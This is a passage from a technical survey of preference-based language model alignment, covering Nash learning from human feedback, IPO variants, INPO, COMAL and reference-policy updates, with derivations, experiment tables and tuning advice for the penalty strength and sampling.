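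α p(π ≻ m_t) − KL(π‖m_t).

This is a mirror-descent step, meaning a gradient step that measures distance by KL divergence. It has the familiar closed form

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ m_t(y) exp(α p(y ≻ m_t)).

The convergence proof combines two inequalities. Moving from the current policy to the mixture satisfies

KL(π*‖m_t) ≤ (1 − ατ) KL(π*‖π_t) + ατ[KL(π*‖π_ref) − KL(m_t‖π_ref)],

where π* is the regularised Nash policy. The mirror step then satisfies

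KL(π*‖π_{t+1}) ≤ KL(π*‖m_t) + α[½ − p(π* ≻ m_t)] + 2α².

When the two are combined, the bracketed terms add up to α times ½ minus the payoff of π* against m_t in the regularised game. An equilibrium policy always receives at least ½, so this amount is never positive. What remains is

KL(π*‖π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ατ) KL(π*‖π_t) + 2α².

With a constant learning rate, this bound levels off at 2α/τ. Munos and colleagues therefore let the rate fall as 2/(τ(t + 2)) and obtain

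KL(π*‖π_T) ≤ 8/(τ²(T + 1)).

This is last-iterate convergence, meaning the final policy itself approaches equilibrium. Many older algorithms for games guarantee this only for an average of all past policies, so a language model developer would have to store those policies.

The bound doesn't depend on the number of possible responses, but it is loose when τ is small. At τ = 0.008, the value Munos and colleagues used for language models, it is still 12.5 after 10,000 updates. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 1.25 million updates. The bound also assumes that each update uses exact win rates for every response.

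Munos and colleagues introduced the mixture partly because they did not expect plain self-play to converge. The penalty turns out to be enough, at least in theory. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues analyse the same mirror step with the current policy as the opponent and prove that, for α up to τ/(τ² + ½),

KL(π*‖π_{k+1}) ≤ (1 − ατ/2)^k KL(π*‖π_ref).

With the largest allowed step, this bound halves about every 70 updates at τ = 0.1 and about every 11,000 at τ = 0.008. The mixture is therefore not necessary for convergence when updates are exact, although it could still help when they are noisy.

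### The policy-gradient version and IPO-MD

A language model can't carry out the mirror step exactly, so Munos and colleagues replace it with a gradient step. They sample y from the policy and y' from the mixture, then move the parameters along

∇log π(y) [p(y ≻ y') − ½ − τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y))].

In this version, called Nash-MD-PG, β is a separate setting. At β = 0 the method is self-play, and at β = 1 it trains a best response to the reference policy.

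Gradient steps can behave differently from mirror steps. In the three-response cycle from the section on opponents, the IPO policy was about (0.45, 0.05, 0.50). A self-play mirror step raises response 2 the most on a log scale, because that response has the most to gain. But if each response has its own logit, a gradient step also multiplies each change by the response's current probability. It therefore raises response 3's logit about three times as much as response 2's, because the policy gives response 3 more often.

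Sampling from the mixture is also difficult, because its normalising constant is a sum over all possible responses. Munos and colleagues instead mix the two models' logits one token at a time, which is practical but doesn't produce exactly the same distribution over whole responses.

IPO-MD, which Calandriello and colleagues introduced, applies the ordinary IPO loss to pairs in which both responses come from the mixture. It stops at the same policy as Nash-MD-PG,

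π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(p(y ≻ m)/τ).

For β above zero, this is a best response to the mixture and generally not the regularised Nash policy. Raising both sides to the power 1 − β and multiplying by π_ref(y)^β gives

m(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp((1 − β) p(y ≻ m)/τ),

so the mixture is the regularised Nash policy for a penalty of τ/(1 − β). At β = 0.125 that penalty is 14% stronger than τ. The trained policy overshoots this equilibrium, with log-ratios to the reference that are 14% larger than the mixture's.

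The published formula for the IPO-MD gradient contains a small mistake because it relies on ∇log π averaging to zero under the mixture, which is generally true only under π itself. In the example with probabilities 0.9 and 0.75, the average derivative with respect to the first response's logit is −0.15. The stationary point is still correct, because it follows directly from the IPO optimum.

### Summarisation experiments from 2023 and 2024

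Both groups tested their methods on summarisation with encoder-decoder models from Google's T5X family. The policies had 770 million parameters, and the preference and reward models had 3 billion. The groups trained the preference and reward models on 92,820 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts and used PaLM 2 as the judge. The results date from 2023 and 2024 and cover only one task, with models far smaller than current ones.

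Munos and colleagues trained each policy for 10,000 steps. Their preference model agreed with human raters about 78% of the time, and their reward model about 76%. The table shows how often PaLM 2 preferred Nash-MD-PG's summaries for each value of β.

| β | Against RLHF | Against self-play |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 48.9% | 50.0% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% | 59.2% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% | 50.4% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% | 54.5% |
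| 0.5 | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% | 45.1% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% | 31.0% |
| 1 (fixed opponent) | 14.8% | 21.1% |

A little mixing seems to help, but a lot clearly hurts. The best value of β is less certain. The win rate drops between β = 0.125 and β = 0.25 and then rises again, even though the sampling error is at most about 2.3 percentage points, which suggests that results vary by several points between training runs.

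The result also depends on the judge. Self-play scored 74% against RLHF under the preference model used in training, with the KL terms included, but the two were about even when judged by PaLM 2. Self-play may have learned to respond in ways that raised its score under the training model but not under PaLM 2, although the KL terms could also explain part of the gap.

Calandriello and colleagues tuned the methods more thoroughly. They trained for up to 30,000 steps on prompts from XSum, a dataset of news articles, and repeated each method's best setting with three random seeds. One baseline was SLiC, which resembles DPO but stops widening the gap between two responses once that gap is large enough. All the methods below generated new responses during training.

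| Opponent | Online IPO wins | IPO-MD wins |
|---|---|---|
| Online IPO | – | 48.5% |
| IPO-MD | 51.5% | – |
| Online DPO | 60.8% | 60.0% |
| Online SLiC | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Nash-MD-PG | 62.1% | 60.8% |
| RLHF policy gradient | 79.1% | 77.8% |

Online IPO and IPO-MD are statistically tied, so the mixture brought no benefit here. Their lead over RLHF is hard to interpret because the RLHF model was a fixed baseline chosen after 10,000 steps, while the developers selected every other method's checkpoint for its win rate against that baseline.

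The penalties are also puzzling, because the best τ was 1 for online IPO and 0.008 for Nash-MD-PG, even though the two methods have nearly the same objective. At τ = 1, the exact solution makes no response more than 2.72 times as likely as under the reference, so it can't beat any rival more than 2.72 times as often as the reference does. The RLHF model of Munos and colleagues beat the reference in 99% of comparisons. If the RLHF baseline here was similarly strong, an exact online IPO policy would beat it less than 3% of the time. Either the code scaled the log-probabilities differently, perhaps by averaging them over tokens, or training ended far from the exact solution. Developers shouldn't copy these values without checking.

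Online methods also did much better than offline ones in these experiments. Calandriello and colleagues caution that their setup favours online training, because the starting model could already write good summaries.

### Learning in rounds with INPO

Online IPO needs new responses for every gradient step. Iterative Nash policy optimisation (INPO) instead collects a batch of comparisons, trains on it for a while and then collects another. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, derive it from the self-play mirror step,

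π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(ατ) π_t(y)^(1−ατ) exp(α p(y ≻ π_t)).

Some earlier self-play methods estimate the win rate p(y ≻ π_t) of each response, which takes many comparisons. INPO avoids this with the argument behind the IPO loss, in which single verdicts replace win rates. For a winner y_w and a loser y_l sampled from π_t, it minimises the average of

(log[π(y_w)/π(y_l)] − ατ log[π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)] − (1 − ατ) log[π_t(y_w)/π_t(y_l)] − α/2)².

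When α = 1/τ, this is the ordinary IPO loss on pairs sampled from the current policy, and each round computes a full best response. A smaller α keeps the new policy closer to the previous one.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the duality gap of the average policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. The proof relies on no-regret learning, in which a player's average loss approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. Their experiments use the final policy after only three rounds, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to them.

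The experiments started from a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and compared INPO with DPO trained in similar rounds. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-controlled, and the Arena-Hard scores are win rates against an older GPT-4 on 500 technical problems.

| Method | Source of preferences | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 16.0% | 10.2% |
| Iterative DPO | BT reward model | 28.3% | 24.2% |
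| Iterative DPO | Pairwise preference model | 28.5% | 30.6% |
| INPO | BT reward model | 37.5% | 34.0% |
| INPO | Pairwise preference model | 41.5% | 38.3% |

INPO leads by about 9 points on AlpacaEval 2 even when a BT reward model supplies the preferences, so most of that gain can't come from handling cyclic preferences. With the pairwise model, removing the penalty for moving away from the original reference policy lowered the score from 41.5% to 37.5% and made the answers slightly longer.

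The experiment also departs from the derivation, which assumes that the two responses in each pair are independent draws from the policy. Zhang and colleagues generated eight responses for each prompt and trained on the best and the worst, so the minimiser of the loss on these pairs is no longer the mirror step.

### Optimistic and proximal-point methods

Optimistic mirror descent uses the latest gradient to anticipate the opponent's next move and respond to it, which makes the two players less likely to cycle. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, prove a duality gap of order 1/T with this approach. Ignoring constants, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes about 100 rounds, compared with 10,000 at a rate of 1/√T. The final policy also converges exponentially fast. The paper reports better results than earlier RLHF algorithms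 on several benchmarks.

These theorems assume that each response's probability can be adjusted separately. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* studies gradient steps on policies with shared parameters and proves that online IPO converges if τ is large enough and the parameterisation is well behaved. It is unclear whether training needs the condition on τ or only the proof does. In the paper's simulated games, online IPO at small τ didn't improve steadily.

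The proposed remedy adds a second KL penalty, with weight κ, towards a recent copy of the policy. The developer solves this more strongly penalised game, updates the copy and repeats. Once the policy stops changing, it equals the copy and the second penalty has no effect, so the solution is still the regularised Nash policy for the original τ. If each game is solved exactly, the bound on the remaining KL divergence shrinks by a factor of 1 + τ/(2κ) with each update of the copy. At κ = 10τ, the bound halves about every 14 updates.

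The practical version, Nash Prox, moves the copy's parameters slightly towards the current ones after every gradient step, without first solving each game. The experiments fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model supplying preferences and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model judging the results. Nash Prox beat online IPO in 56.3% of comparisons and online DPO in 53.4%.

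Online DPO also beat online IPO, winning 52.8% of comparisons, although online DPO had diverged in the paper's simulated game. Aiming at the correct equilibrium is evidently not enough to make a language model's answers better, at least with these settings.

### Moving the reference with COMAL

COMAL, an algorithm by Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, removes the original penalty by using each game's solution as the reference for the next. If the process converges, the policy equals its own reference, so the penalty has no effect and the policy is an equilibrium of the game without a penalty.

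In the three-response cycle with π_ref = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and τ = 0.1, the first solution is about (0.40, 0.21, 0.39), and its best rival beats it 55.5% of the time. Solving the game again with this solution as the reference gives (0.30, 0.30, 0.40) and lowers the best rival's win rate to 53.0%. A third round, still with τ = 0.1, lowers it to 51.5%.

Under the support assumption discussed earlier, no round moves the policy further from the unpenalised equilibrium, and the sequence converges to an equilibrium. The sequence still converges if the developer solves each game approximately, provided the approximations are good enough. A developer could instead solve a single game with a very small τ. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues show that this gets within ε of the unpenalised equilibrium in about 1/ε² mirror steps, ignoring logarithmic factors.

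The ICLR 2026 version of their paper tests the method on larger models than the 1.5-billion-parameter one described earlier. They trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B for 18 rounds, using INPO within each game and updating the reference every six rounds. They used the average of two reward models for both the preferences and the win rates, and GPT-4 to judge responses on the two benchmarks.

| Model and method | COMAL's win rate against it | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
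|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, iterative IPO | 60.3% | 50.6% | 43.8% |
| Llama, INPO | 64.2% | 51.6% | 41.0% |
| Llama, COMAL | – | 53.5% | 41.3% |
| Qwen, iterative IPO | 56.9% | 42.9% | 64.5% |
| Qwen, INPO | 57.9% | 39.8% | 62.2% |
| Qwen, COMAL | – | 42.2% | 63.0% |

COMAL wins clearly when the preferences used for training are also used to judge the outputs. Most of that lead disappears when GPT-4 is the judge, and iterative IPO, which updates its reference every round, does better on three of the four benchmark scores. These benchmarks compare each model with a fixed opponent, which isn't what COMAL optimises for, but the results give a developer who wants better answers in general little reason to prefer COMAL.

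The methods in the Llama comparison also received different amounts of training. INPO and iterative IPO, each with its best penalty, deteriorated after six rounds, so Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues used the best earlier checkpoint of each. COMAL completed all 18 rounds, with a much stronger penalty after the sixth round.

### Memory, comparisons and tuning

All these methods need the policy, the reference and some source of preferences. The table lists what each one adds to online IPO.

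| Method | Additional computation or memory | Additional settings |
|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD-PG, IPO-MD | The reference model runs at every generated token | Mixture weight β |
| INPO | Log-probabilities under the previous round's policy | Step size α, number of rounds |
| Nash Prox | A slowly updated copy of the policy | Penalty κ, update rate of the copy |
| COMAL with INPO | As for INPO, plus a new reference at intervals | As for INPO, plus when to move the reference |

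Mixture sampling can add the most computation. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* leaves Nash-MD out of its language-model experiments because the available implementation would have needed roughly 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration. INPO's extra model adds less overhead because the responses don't change within a round. A developer can compute their log-probabilities once, store them and unload the model. Nash Prox must evaluate its copy throughout training, but the copy takes little memory if the developer trains small adapters on a shared base model.

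All these experiments use models as raters because they need so many preference queries. A full run of online IPO in the summarisation experiments compares 32 pairs at each of 30,000 steps, or 960,000 pairs. INPO generated eight responses for each of 60,000 prompts, or 480,000 in total. Comparing every pair of responses to a prompt would take 28 queries, while a tournament can find the best and worst with 10, or 600,000 across all prompts. COMAL's 18 rounds involved about 900,000 responses, and each run took around 100 hours on eight GPUs, about as long as INPO and iterative IPO.

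## Setting the penalty, the reference and the sampling over repeated rounds

A developer who trains in rounds, as with INPO or COMAL, must choose the penalty strength τ, the source of the responses that raters compare, and whether the reference stays fixed or follows the policy. Chen and colleagues analyse how these settings interact under IPO. They assume known preference probabilities and an exact IPO optimum in every round, so their theorems do not cover sampling noise or imperfect training.

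### Sampling and the ranking of responses

IPO ranks responses by p(y ≻ μ), once the reference policy's own preferences are set aside. A response that beats every other one may still not come first, as in the earlier example where A won 51% of its comparisons and B beat C 90% of the time. More generally, if A beats both B and C with probability ½ + ε, and B beats C with probability ½ + b, then

p(A ≻ μ) − p(B ≻ μ) = ε − bμ(C).

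B ranks above A whenever A's margin ε is smaller than bμ(C). If a developer fixes any μ in advance that sometimes produces C, some preferences will have an ε small enough to rank B first. In the earlier example, A ranks first only if C makes up less than 2.5% of the samples.

A developer who knew the preferences could solve this by drawing nearly every response from A. A wins half its comparisons with itself and everything else wins less than half against A, so A ranks first. Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for the Smith set. Each member of the set wins at least half its comparisons with some mixture of the members, and each outsider wins less than half against that same mixture, so sampling mostly from the mixture ranks every member above every outsider.

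In practice the developer doesn't know which response is best. A good model produces good responses more often than a uniform sampler would, which helps but may not be enough. For example, if the model gives A 35% of the time, B 60% and C 5%, IPO still ranks B first.

Getting the whole order right can be impossible. In the table below, each response beats all those after it.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
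| **1** | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| **2** | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| **3** | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| **4** | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

IPO ranks 1 above 2 only if responses 1 and 2 make up more than half of the samples. It ranks 3 above 4 only if responses 3 and 4 make up more than two thirds. No μ does both. (Chen and colleagues state that such tables exist, but the one they print seems to contain a typing error, because sampling mostly responses 1 and 2 ranks all four correctly.)

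These problems disappear when preferences are strongly transitive, meaning that if i ranks above j and j above k, then i beats k at least as often as i beats j and at least as often as j beats k. A higher-ranked response then does at least as well as a lower-ranked one against every possible opponent. Averaging over opponents can't reverse that, so IPO keeps the order under any μ. BT preferences are always strongly transitive, but those in the example with A, B and C are not, because A beats C less often than B does.

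### Sampling strong responses more often

Even when μ can't change the order of the responses, it changes how far apart IPO pushes them. Suppose the BT model holds, with reward 1 for A, 0 for B and −5 for a group of poor responses. A beats B 73% of the time, and both beat the poor responses more than 99% of the time. If A and B each make up 10% of the samples from μ, their win rates against μ differ by only 0.05, because most comparisons are with poor responses, which both nearly always beat. If A and B each make up 45%, the difference is 0.21. At τ = 0.1, IPO multiplies the odds of A over B by 1.6 in the first case and by 8.0 in the second.

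Chen and colleagues prove that shifting μ towards higher-ranked responses widens the gap between two responses if the better one's advantage is concentrated among strong opponents. The gap between two poor responses can narrow, since both almost always lose to strong opponents.

DPO would give the same policy under both sampling distributions here, because the preferences follow the BT model exactly. Chen and colleagues show that this is the only case in which DPO's solution never depends on μ. With any other preferences, collecting more data from the same source doesn't remove the dependence.

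### The update from one round to the next

In round t, Chen and colleagues draw responses from

μ_t = λπ_t + (1 − λ)μ_0,

where π_t is the current policy and μ_0 is a fixed source, such as an older model. The reference for the round is proportional to π_t^α π_ref^(1−α), so α sets how closely it follows the policy. (In the previous section α was a learning rate.) The IPO solution then gives

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1−α) π_t(y)^α exp(p(y ≻ μ_t)/τ).

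If training settles down, π_{t+1} and π_t are the same policy π. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(p(y ≻ μ)/(τ(1 − α))), with μ = λπ + (1 − λ)μ_0.

A reference that follows the policy therefore weakens the penalty from τ to τ(1 − α). At τ = 0.1 and α = 0.9, training can converge only to the policy that a fixed reference and a penalty of 0.01 would produce. When λ = 1, this policy is the regularised Nash policy for the weaker penalty.

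### Oscillation when preferences form a cycle

Training doesn't always converge. For example, three responses can form a rock-paper-scissors cycle, where 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1, each with probability ½ + a. If π_ref and μ_0 are uniform, the uniform policy is a fixed point, and we can test its stability by starting the policy slightly away from it.

Write the policy as 1/3 + δ(y), where the three deviations add up to zero. To first order, the reference contributes 3αδ(y) to the logit of y. The win rate of response 1 changes by λa(δ(2) − δ(3)), and those of the other two follow the same pattern around the cycle. Call these changes λv(y). Near the uniform policy, a small change in a logit changes the probability by a third as much, apart from normalisation, so the next deviation is

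δ'(y) = αδ(y) + λv(y)/(3τ).

Two facts about v finish the derivation. Multiplying v by δ and adding over the three responses gives zero, so v is at right angles to δ. Because the deviations sum to zero, the squared length of v is 3a² times that of δ. By Pythagoras, each round multiplies the squared length of the deviation by

α² + a²λ²/(3τ²).

If this exceeds 1, the policy spirals away from the uniform policy. With a = 0.3, α = 0 and λ = 1, that happens when τ is below 0.3/√3, or about 0.17. For DPO the threshold is four times as high, because log-odds change four times as fast as probabilities near ½.

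The swings grow quickly. At τ = 0.1, a policy that starts at (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) reaches (0.77, 0.12, 0.10) after four rounds. In the fifth round it gives response 3 about 86% of the time, because response 3 beats response 1.

Chen and colleagues also prove that training converges from any starting policy, for any preferences, if

α + λ‖A‖/(2τ) < 1.

Here A is the preference table with ½ subtracted from every entry, and ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. In the cycle, ‖A‖ is √3 a, or 0.52, so with the same settings the theorem guarantees convergence when τ is above about 0.26.

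The two thresholds differ because the theorem covers every policy along the way. A change in the logits affects probabilities most when the policy splits evenly between two responses, where the factor is 1/2. At the uniform policy the factor is 1/3, so the thresholds differ by a factor of 1.5. Between 0.17 and 0.26, small deviations shrink to zero, but the theorem doesn't cover policies that start far from uniform.

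A moving reference widens the gap between the τ that the theorem requires and the τ below which the uniform policy becomes unstable. At α = 0.5, the theorem requires τ above 0.52, but the policy becomes unstable only below 0.20. The gap widens because the theorem adds the effects of α and λ as if they pointed in the same direction, while in the cycle they are at right angles.

At a given τ, a larger α makes oscillation more likely, and α = 1 always causes it in this example. Raising τ and α together can make it less likely. Suppose the developer wants the regularised Nash policy for a penalty of 0.05. With τ = 0.05 and α = 0, each round multiplies a small deviation by about 3.5. With τ = 0.4 and α = 0.875, the fixed point is the same, but each round multiplies the deviation by 0.98. The second choice takes smaller steps towards the same policy, much as INPO does. COMAL can replace its reference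 completely because it solves each game to equilibrium before moving the reference. The update here only replies to the previous policy.

### Collapse when preferences are transitive

Strongly transitive preferences cause a different problem. Take two responses, of which the first wins 60% of the time. The difference between their win rates is 0.1 against any opponent, so the log-odds of giving the first response follow

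next log-odds = α × current log-odds + (1 − α) × reference log-odds + 0.1/τ.

With a uniform reference, the log-odds of the first response approach 0.1/(τ(1 − α)). At τ = 0.1, the policy eventually gives that response 73% of the time if α = 0, 88% if α = 0.5 and 99.995% if α = 0.9. If α = 1, the log-odds rise by 1 every round without limit, so the policy becomes nearly certain to give the first response even though only a modest majority of raters prefer it.

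A more diverse reference can't prevent this, because it only adds a constant to the final log-odds. If the reference favours the second response nine to one, the constant is −2.2, and at α = 0.9 the policy still gives the first response 99.96% of the time. A more diverse μ_0 doesn't prevent it either, because the better response has the higher win rate under any sampling distribution.

Chen and colleagues prove a general version in terms of λ/(τ(1 − α)). Provided no two neighbours in the order have identical win rates against every opponent, the best response's probability eventually exceeds

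1 − 1/(exp(λδ/(2τ(1 − α))) − 1),

where δ is 1 − λ times the smallest difference in win rate against μ_0 between neighbours. They conclude that more sampling from the current policy encourages collapse. The bound gives only partial support for this, because the factor 1 − λ inside δ means that it weakens again once λ passes ½. In the two-response example λ has no effect at all. The dependence on τ(1 − α) is much firmer, since it follows directly from the fixed-point equation.

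For α below 1, this collapse is convergence to the correct solution for a very weak penalty. It is a mistake only if the developer thought the penalty was still τ.

### A simulation with HelpSteer ratings

Chen and colleagues tested the theory on tables built from HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset in which people rate responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took 7,497 prompts with four responses each. For every pair of responses, they picked one of the five attributes at random and set the preference probability to the logistic function of the difference in ratings. They kept only the 118 tables with cycles and the 4,924 that were strongly transitive.

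They applied the update for 3,000 rounds to each table, starting from the uniform policy. On the cyclic tables, the average size of the oscillations grew with both α and λ/τ, though it varied a lot from table to table. On the strongly transitive tables, raising either quantity drove the policy's entropy towards zero. But when they varied λ separately from τ, a larger λ slightly raised the final entropy, which is another reason to doubt that sampling from the policy is a main cause of collapse. The same patterns appeared in two example tables when they estimated each preference from only five simulated comparisons.

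The experiment applies the exact formula to tables of four responses rather than training a language model, so it can't show whether real training oscillates within the few rounds that developers usually run. It is also weak evidence of how common cycles are. Only 1.6% of the tables had one, and those cycles arose from comparing different pairs on different attributes, which no rater did.

### When a fixed reference holds training back

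These results favour a fixed reference, but there is a case for moving it. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study policies trained on a reward by gradient steps. Each response's logit moves in proportion to its current probability, so a common, fairly good response can gain faster than a rarer, better one and make the better one rarer still. Once the best response is rare, its gradient almost vanishes. They construct an example in which the starting model gives the best response at least one time in six, yet the basic policy-gradient method REINFORCE needs exponentially many steps to come close to the maximum reward, even with exact gradients.

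A KL penalty towards the starting model doesn't solve the problem. It has to be weak for the final policy to get near the maximum, and a weak penalty hardly protects the best response early on. Resetting the reference to the latest policy after each round allows a strong penalty in every round. If each round reaches its exact optimum, the policy after t rounds is

π_t(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(t r(y)/τ),

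which is the solution for a fixed reference with penalty τ/t. The average reward is then within τ log(C)/t of the maximum, where C is the number of samples the starting model needs, on average, to produce a best response. With C = 6 and τ = 1, the shortfall after 100 rounds is at most 0.018. Huang and colleagues also prove guarantees for approximate training, but only for policies that adjust weights on fixed features.

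They expect online DPO to stall in the same way. Online IPO can probably stall too, since on average it follows the self-play policy gradient. Offline IPO seems less likely to stall, because the best response appears in its data at the same rate however rare it becomes in the policy.

Resetting the reference is equivalent to setting α = 1, where Chen and colleagues find oscillation and collapse. This is compatible with the results of Huang and colleagues, because they use a fixed reward, which can't contain cycles, and they want the policy to concentrate on the best responses. Such concentration is reasonable when a program can check the answer. When the preferences come from a learned model, each reset also lets the policy move further from the responses on which that model is reliable.

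Resets can still help with a learned reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares them with keeping the original reference and dividing the penalty by the round number. Both procedures have the same optimum in every round if training converges. Resets did best, followed by the falling penalty and then a constant one. The paper's explanation is that a reset keeps the policy close to the region where the reward model proved accurate in the previous round.

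### Moving the reference with DPO or IPO

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) introduced two ways to refresh the reference during DPO training and suggested that they could also work for IPO. A hard update copies the policy into the reference after a set number of steps. A soft update moves the reference's parameters partway towards the policy's. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the soft version as an option in Hugging Face's TRL library. It recommends refreshing the reference because the penalty from a fixed one can grow until it dominates the loss and prevents further improvement.

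In IPO, each hard update of the reference resets the gap between winner and loser to zero, and training then pushes it to the target again. If the data stay the same, k complete rounds therefore have the same solution as one round with penalty τ/k.

Soft updates use a moving average, which gradually loses the original π_ref, whereas the mixture that Chen and colleagues analyse always keeps some of it. A smaller averaging weight slows the drift but doesn't stop it, because the reference keeps moving toward a policy that is still changing. Over many rounds, soft updates resemble α = 1, so a developer who wants a permanent anchor has to add one.

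### What current recipes do

Developers who train on a learned reward usually keep the penalty, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The penalty guards against errors in the reward, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that it also keeps the policy where its language is known to be good.

Practice is more divided for reasoning tasks with checkable answers. Huang and colleagues list several recipes that omit the penalty, including the one for the open Olmo models, and others that keep a fixed reference. Moonshot updated the reference every round when training Kimi K1.5 and K2. The usual argument for dropping the penalty is that a model has to move a long way from its starting point to learn long chains of reasoning. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) responds that this argument often applies to base models that have had no fine-tuning. Its own recipe starts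 from a fine-tuned model and keeps the penalty to preserve entropy. When the KL term begins to dominate the loss, the developers reset the reference and the optimiser's internal state.

Experiments have found drawbacks both to using a KL penalty and to omitting it. In *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), a stronger penalty lowered the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics. But when out-of-date copies of a smaller model generated the training responses, training without a penalty was unstable. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, got worse during training without a KL term when rewards were sparse. The KL term in that experiment penalised divergence from the policy that had generated the current batch, so it limited each step but did not keep the model close to its starting point.

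Without a penalty, nothing in the objective refers to the original model, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) links this to a risk of forgetting earlier abilities. The policy can also lose variety. According to the analysis in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), it keeps only the valid strategies that were most likely at the start.

How the code applies the penalty also matters. *A Comedy of Estimators* got its best results by subtracting τ log(π/π_ref) from each sample's reward. Some code instead puts the log-ratio in the loss and differentiates it. The gradient of that term is proportional to ∇log π, which averages to zero over samples from the current policy, so the term adds noise but no penalty. In the asynchronous experiments, training was unstable both with this version and with no penalty.

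Some developers choose a target divergence and adjust τ automatically to reach it. *PowerGenie* (2026), a system for designing power converters, multiplies the coefficient at each step by exp(c(KL − target)), where c sets the speed of adjustment. This avoids reusing one value of τ across objectives that respond to it differently, such as DPO and IPO. The developer still has to choose the target, and if the reference is refreshed, controlling the KL from it doesn't limit how far the policy moves in total.

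### An order for adjusting the settings

The theory and experiments suggest changing one setting at a time, roughly in this order.

1. Check that the penalty works as intended. Record the KL divergence from the original model even if the reference moves, because the divergence from a refreshed reference drops at every update. Keep several old checkpoints and a judge that plays no part in training.
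2. Adjust τ with a fixed reference. If the KL divergence stays near zero and answers don't improve, lower τ. If the training preference model reports steady gains but the independent judge doesn't, raise it.
3. Increase λ when the policy's answers no longer resemble the stored ones. Then watch for a policy that beats its predecessor but loses to the version from three rounds earlier, which is the pattern the rock-paper-scissors example produces at α = 0. Halving λ and doubling τ have the same effect on stability in that example. A smaller λ makes the result depend more on old data, while a larger τ keeps the policy closer to the reference.
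4. Move the reference only if the KL term dominates the loss while the independent judge still sees improvement. Raise τ at the same time, so that τ(1 − α), or τ/k after k full resets, falls gradually.
5. If entropy keeps falling and answers to the same prompt become nearly identical, reduce α, stop the resets or raise τ. Changing to a more diverse reference will have little effect while τ(1 − α) remains small.

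## How many comparisons a fixed dataset must hold

The theorems about repeated rounds assume the preference probabilities are known. A developer with a fixed dataset has to estimate them from n recorded comparisons, so the trained policy can differ from the equilibrium even if the optimisation is perfect. How far it differs depends on n and on which responses were compared.

### The gap, the candidate models and coverage

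Write J(π, π') for a player's payoff in the regularised preference game. The regularised suboptimality of a policy π is

½ − min_π' J(π, π').

A policy's suboptimality is how far its payoff against its most damaging opponent falls below the equilibrium payoff of ½. Only the regularised Nash policy has a suboptimality of zero. When both players use π, the duality gap is twice the suboptimality, so the IPO policy in the earlier three-response cycle, with a duality gap of 0.07, has a suboptimality of about 0.035.

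With a strong penalty, a developer may need no comparisons at all. By Hoeffding's lemma, a standard bound on averages of exponentials, the reference policy's suboptimality is at most 1/(8τ), where τ is the penalty strength. At τ = 2.5, the reference policy is within 0.05 of the equilibrium payoff without further training.

Most of the theorems assume realisability, meaning that the true preference probabilities belong to a known set P of candidate models. Their guarantees depend on the number of candidates through log(|P|/δ), where δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With 100 million candidates and δ = 0.01, the logarithm is 23. Counting every possible setting of an 8-billion-parameter network with 16-bit weights would raise it to about 89 billion. Grouping models that make nearly identical predictions lowers the count, but 23 is still a very optimistic figure for a language model.

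Coverage describes whether the data compare the responses that matter. Suppose there are three responses and the equilibrium policy always gives A.

- Single-policy coverage requires only that the data contain the responses the equilibrium policy gives. A dataset that compares A with B and never includes C has it.
- Unilateral coverage requires comparisons between the equilibrium policy's responses and anything an opponent might answer. The data must compare A with B and A with C.
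- All-policy coverage requires enough data to evaluate any policy against any other, so the data must also compare B with C.

A coverage coefficient measures how many times larger the average squared error can be on the comparisons that matter than on the whole dataset. If the rarest comparison needed, A against C, makes up a tenth of the data, the coefficient is at most 10, the ratio reached when all the error falls on that comparison.

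### Choosing by the worst plausible model

Ye and colleagues warn that if we simply fit a preference model and solve the game it defines, the resulting policy may exploit the model's mistakes on poorly sampled responses. Their three-step offline algorithm uses pessimism to guard against this.

1. Find the candidate p̂ that makes the recorded verdicts most probable.
2. Keep every candidate q whose squared differences from p̂, summed over the n recorded pairs, come to no more than log(|P|/δ). With high probability, the true model p is among them.
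3. Choose the policy with the highest payoff when both the opponent and the preference model are the worst available.

With a limit of 23, the preference probability of a pair that appears 2,300 times can differ from its estimate by at most 0.1. If a pair appears 23 times or fewer, its preference probability could be any value that the candidate set allows, so a response gets no credit for winning its only comparison.

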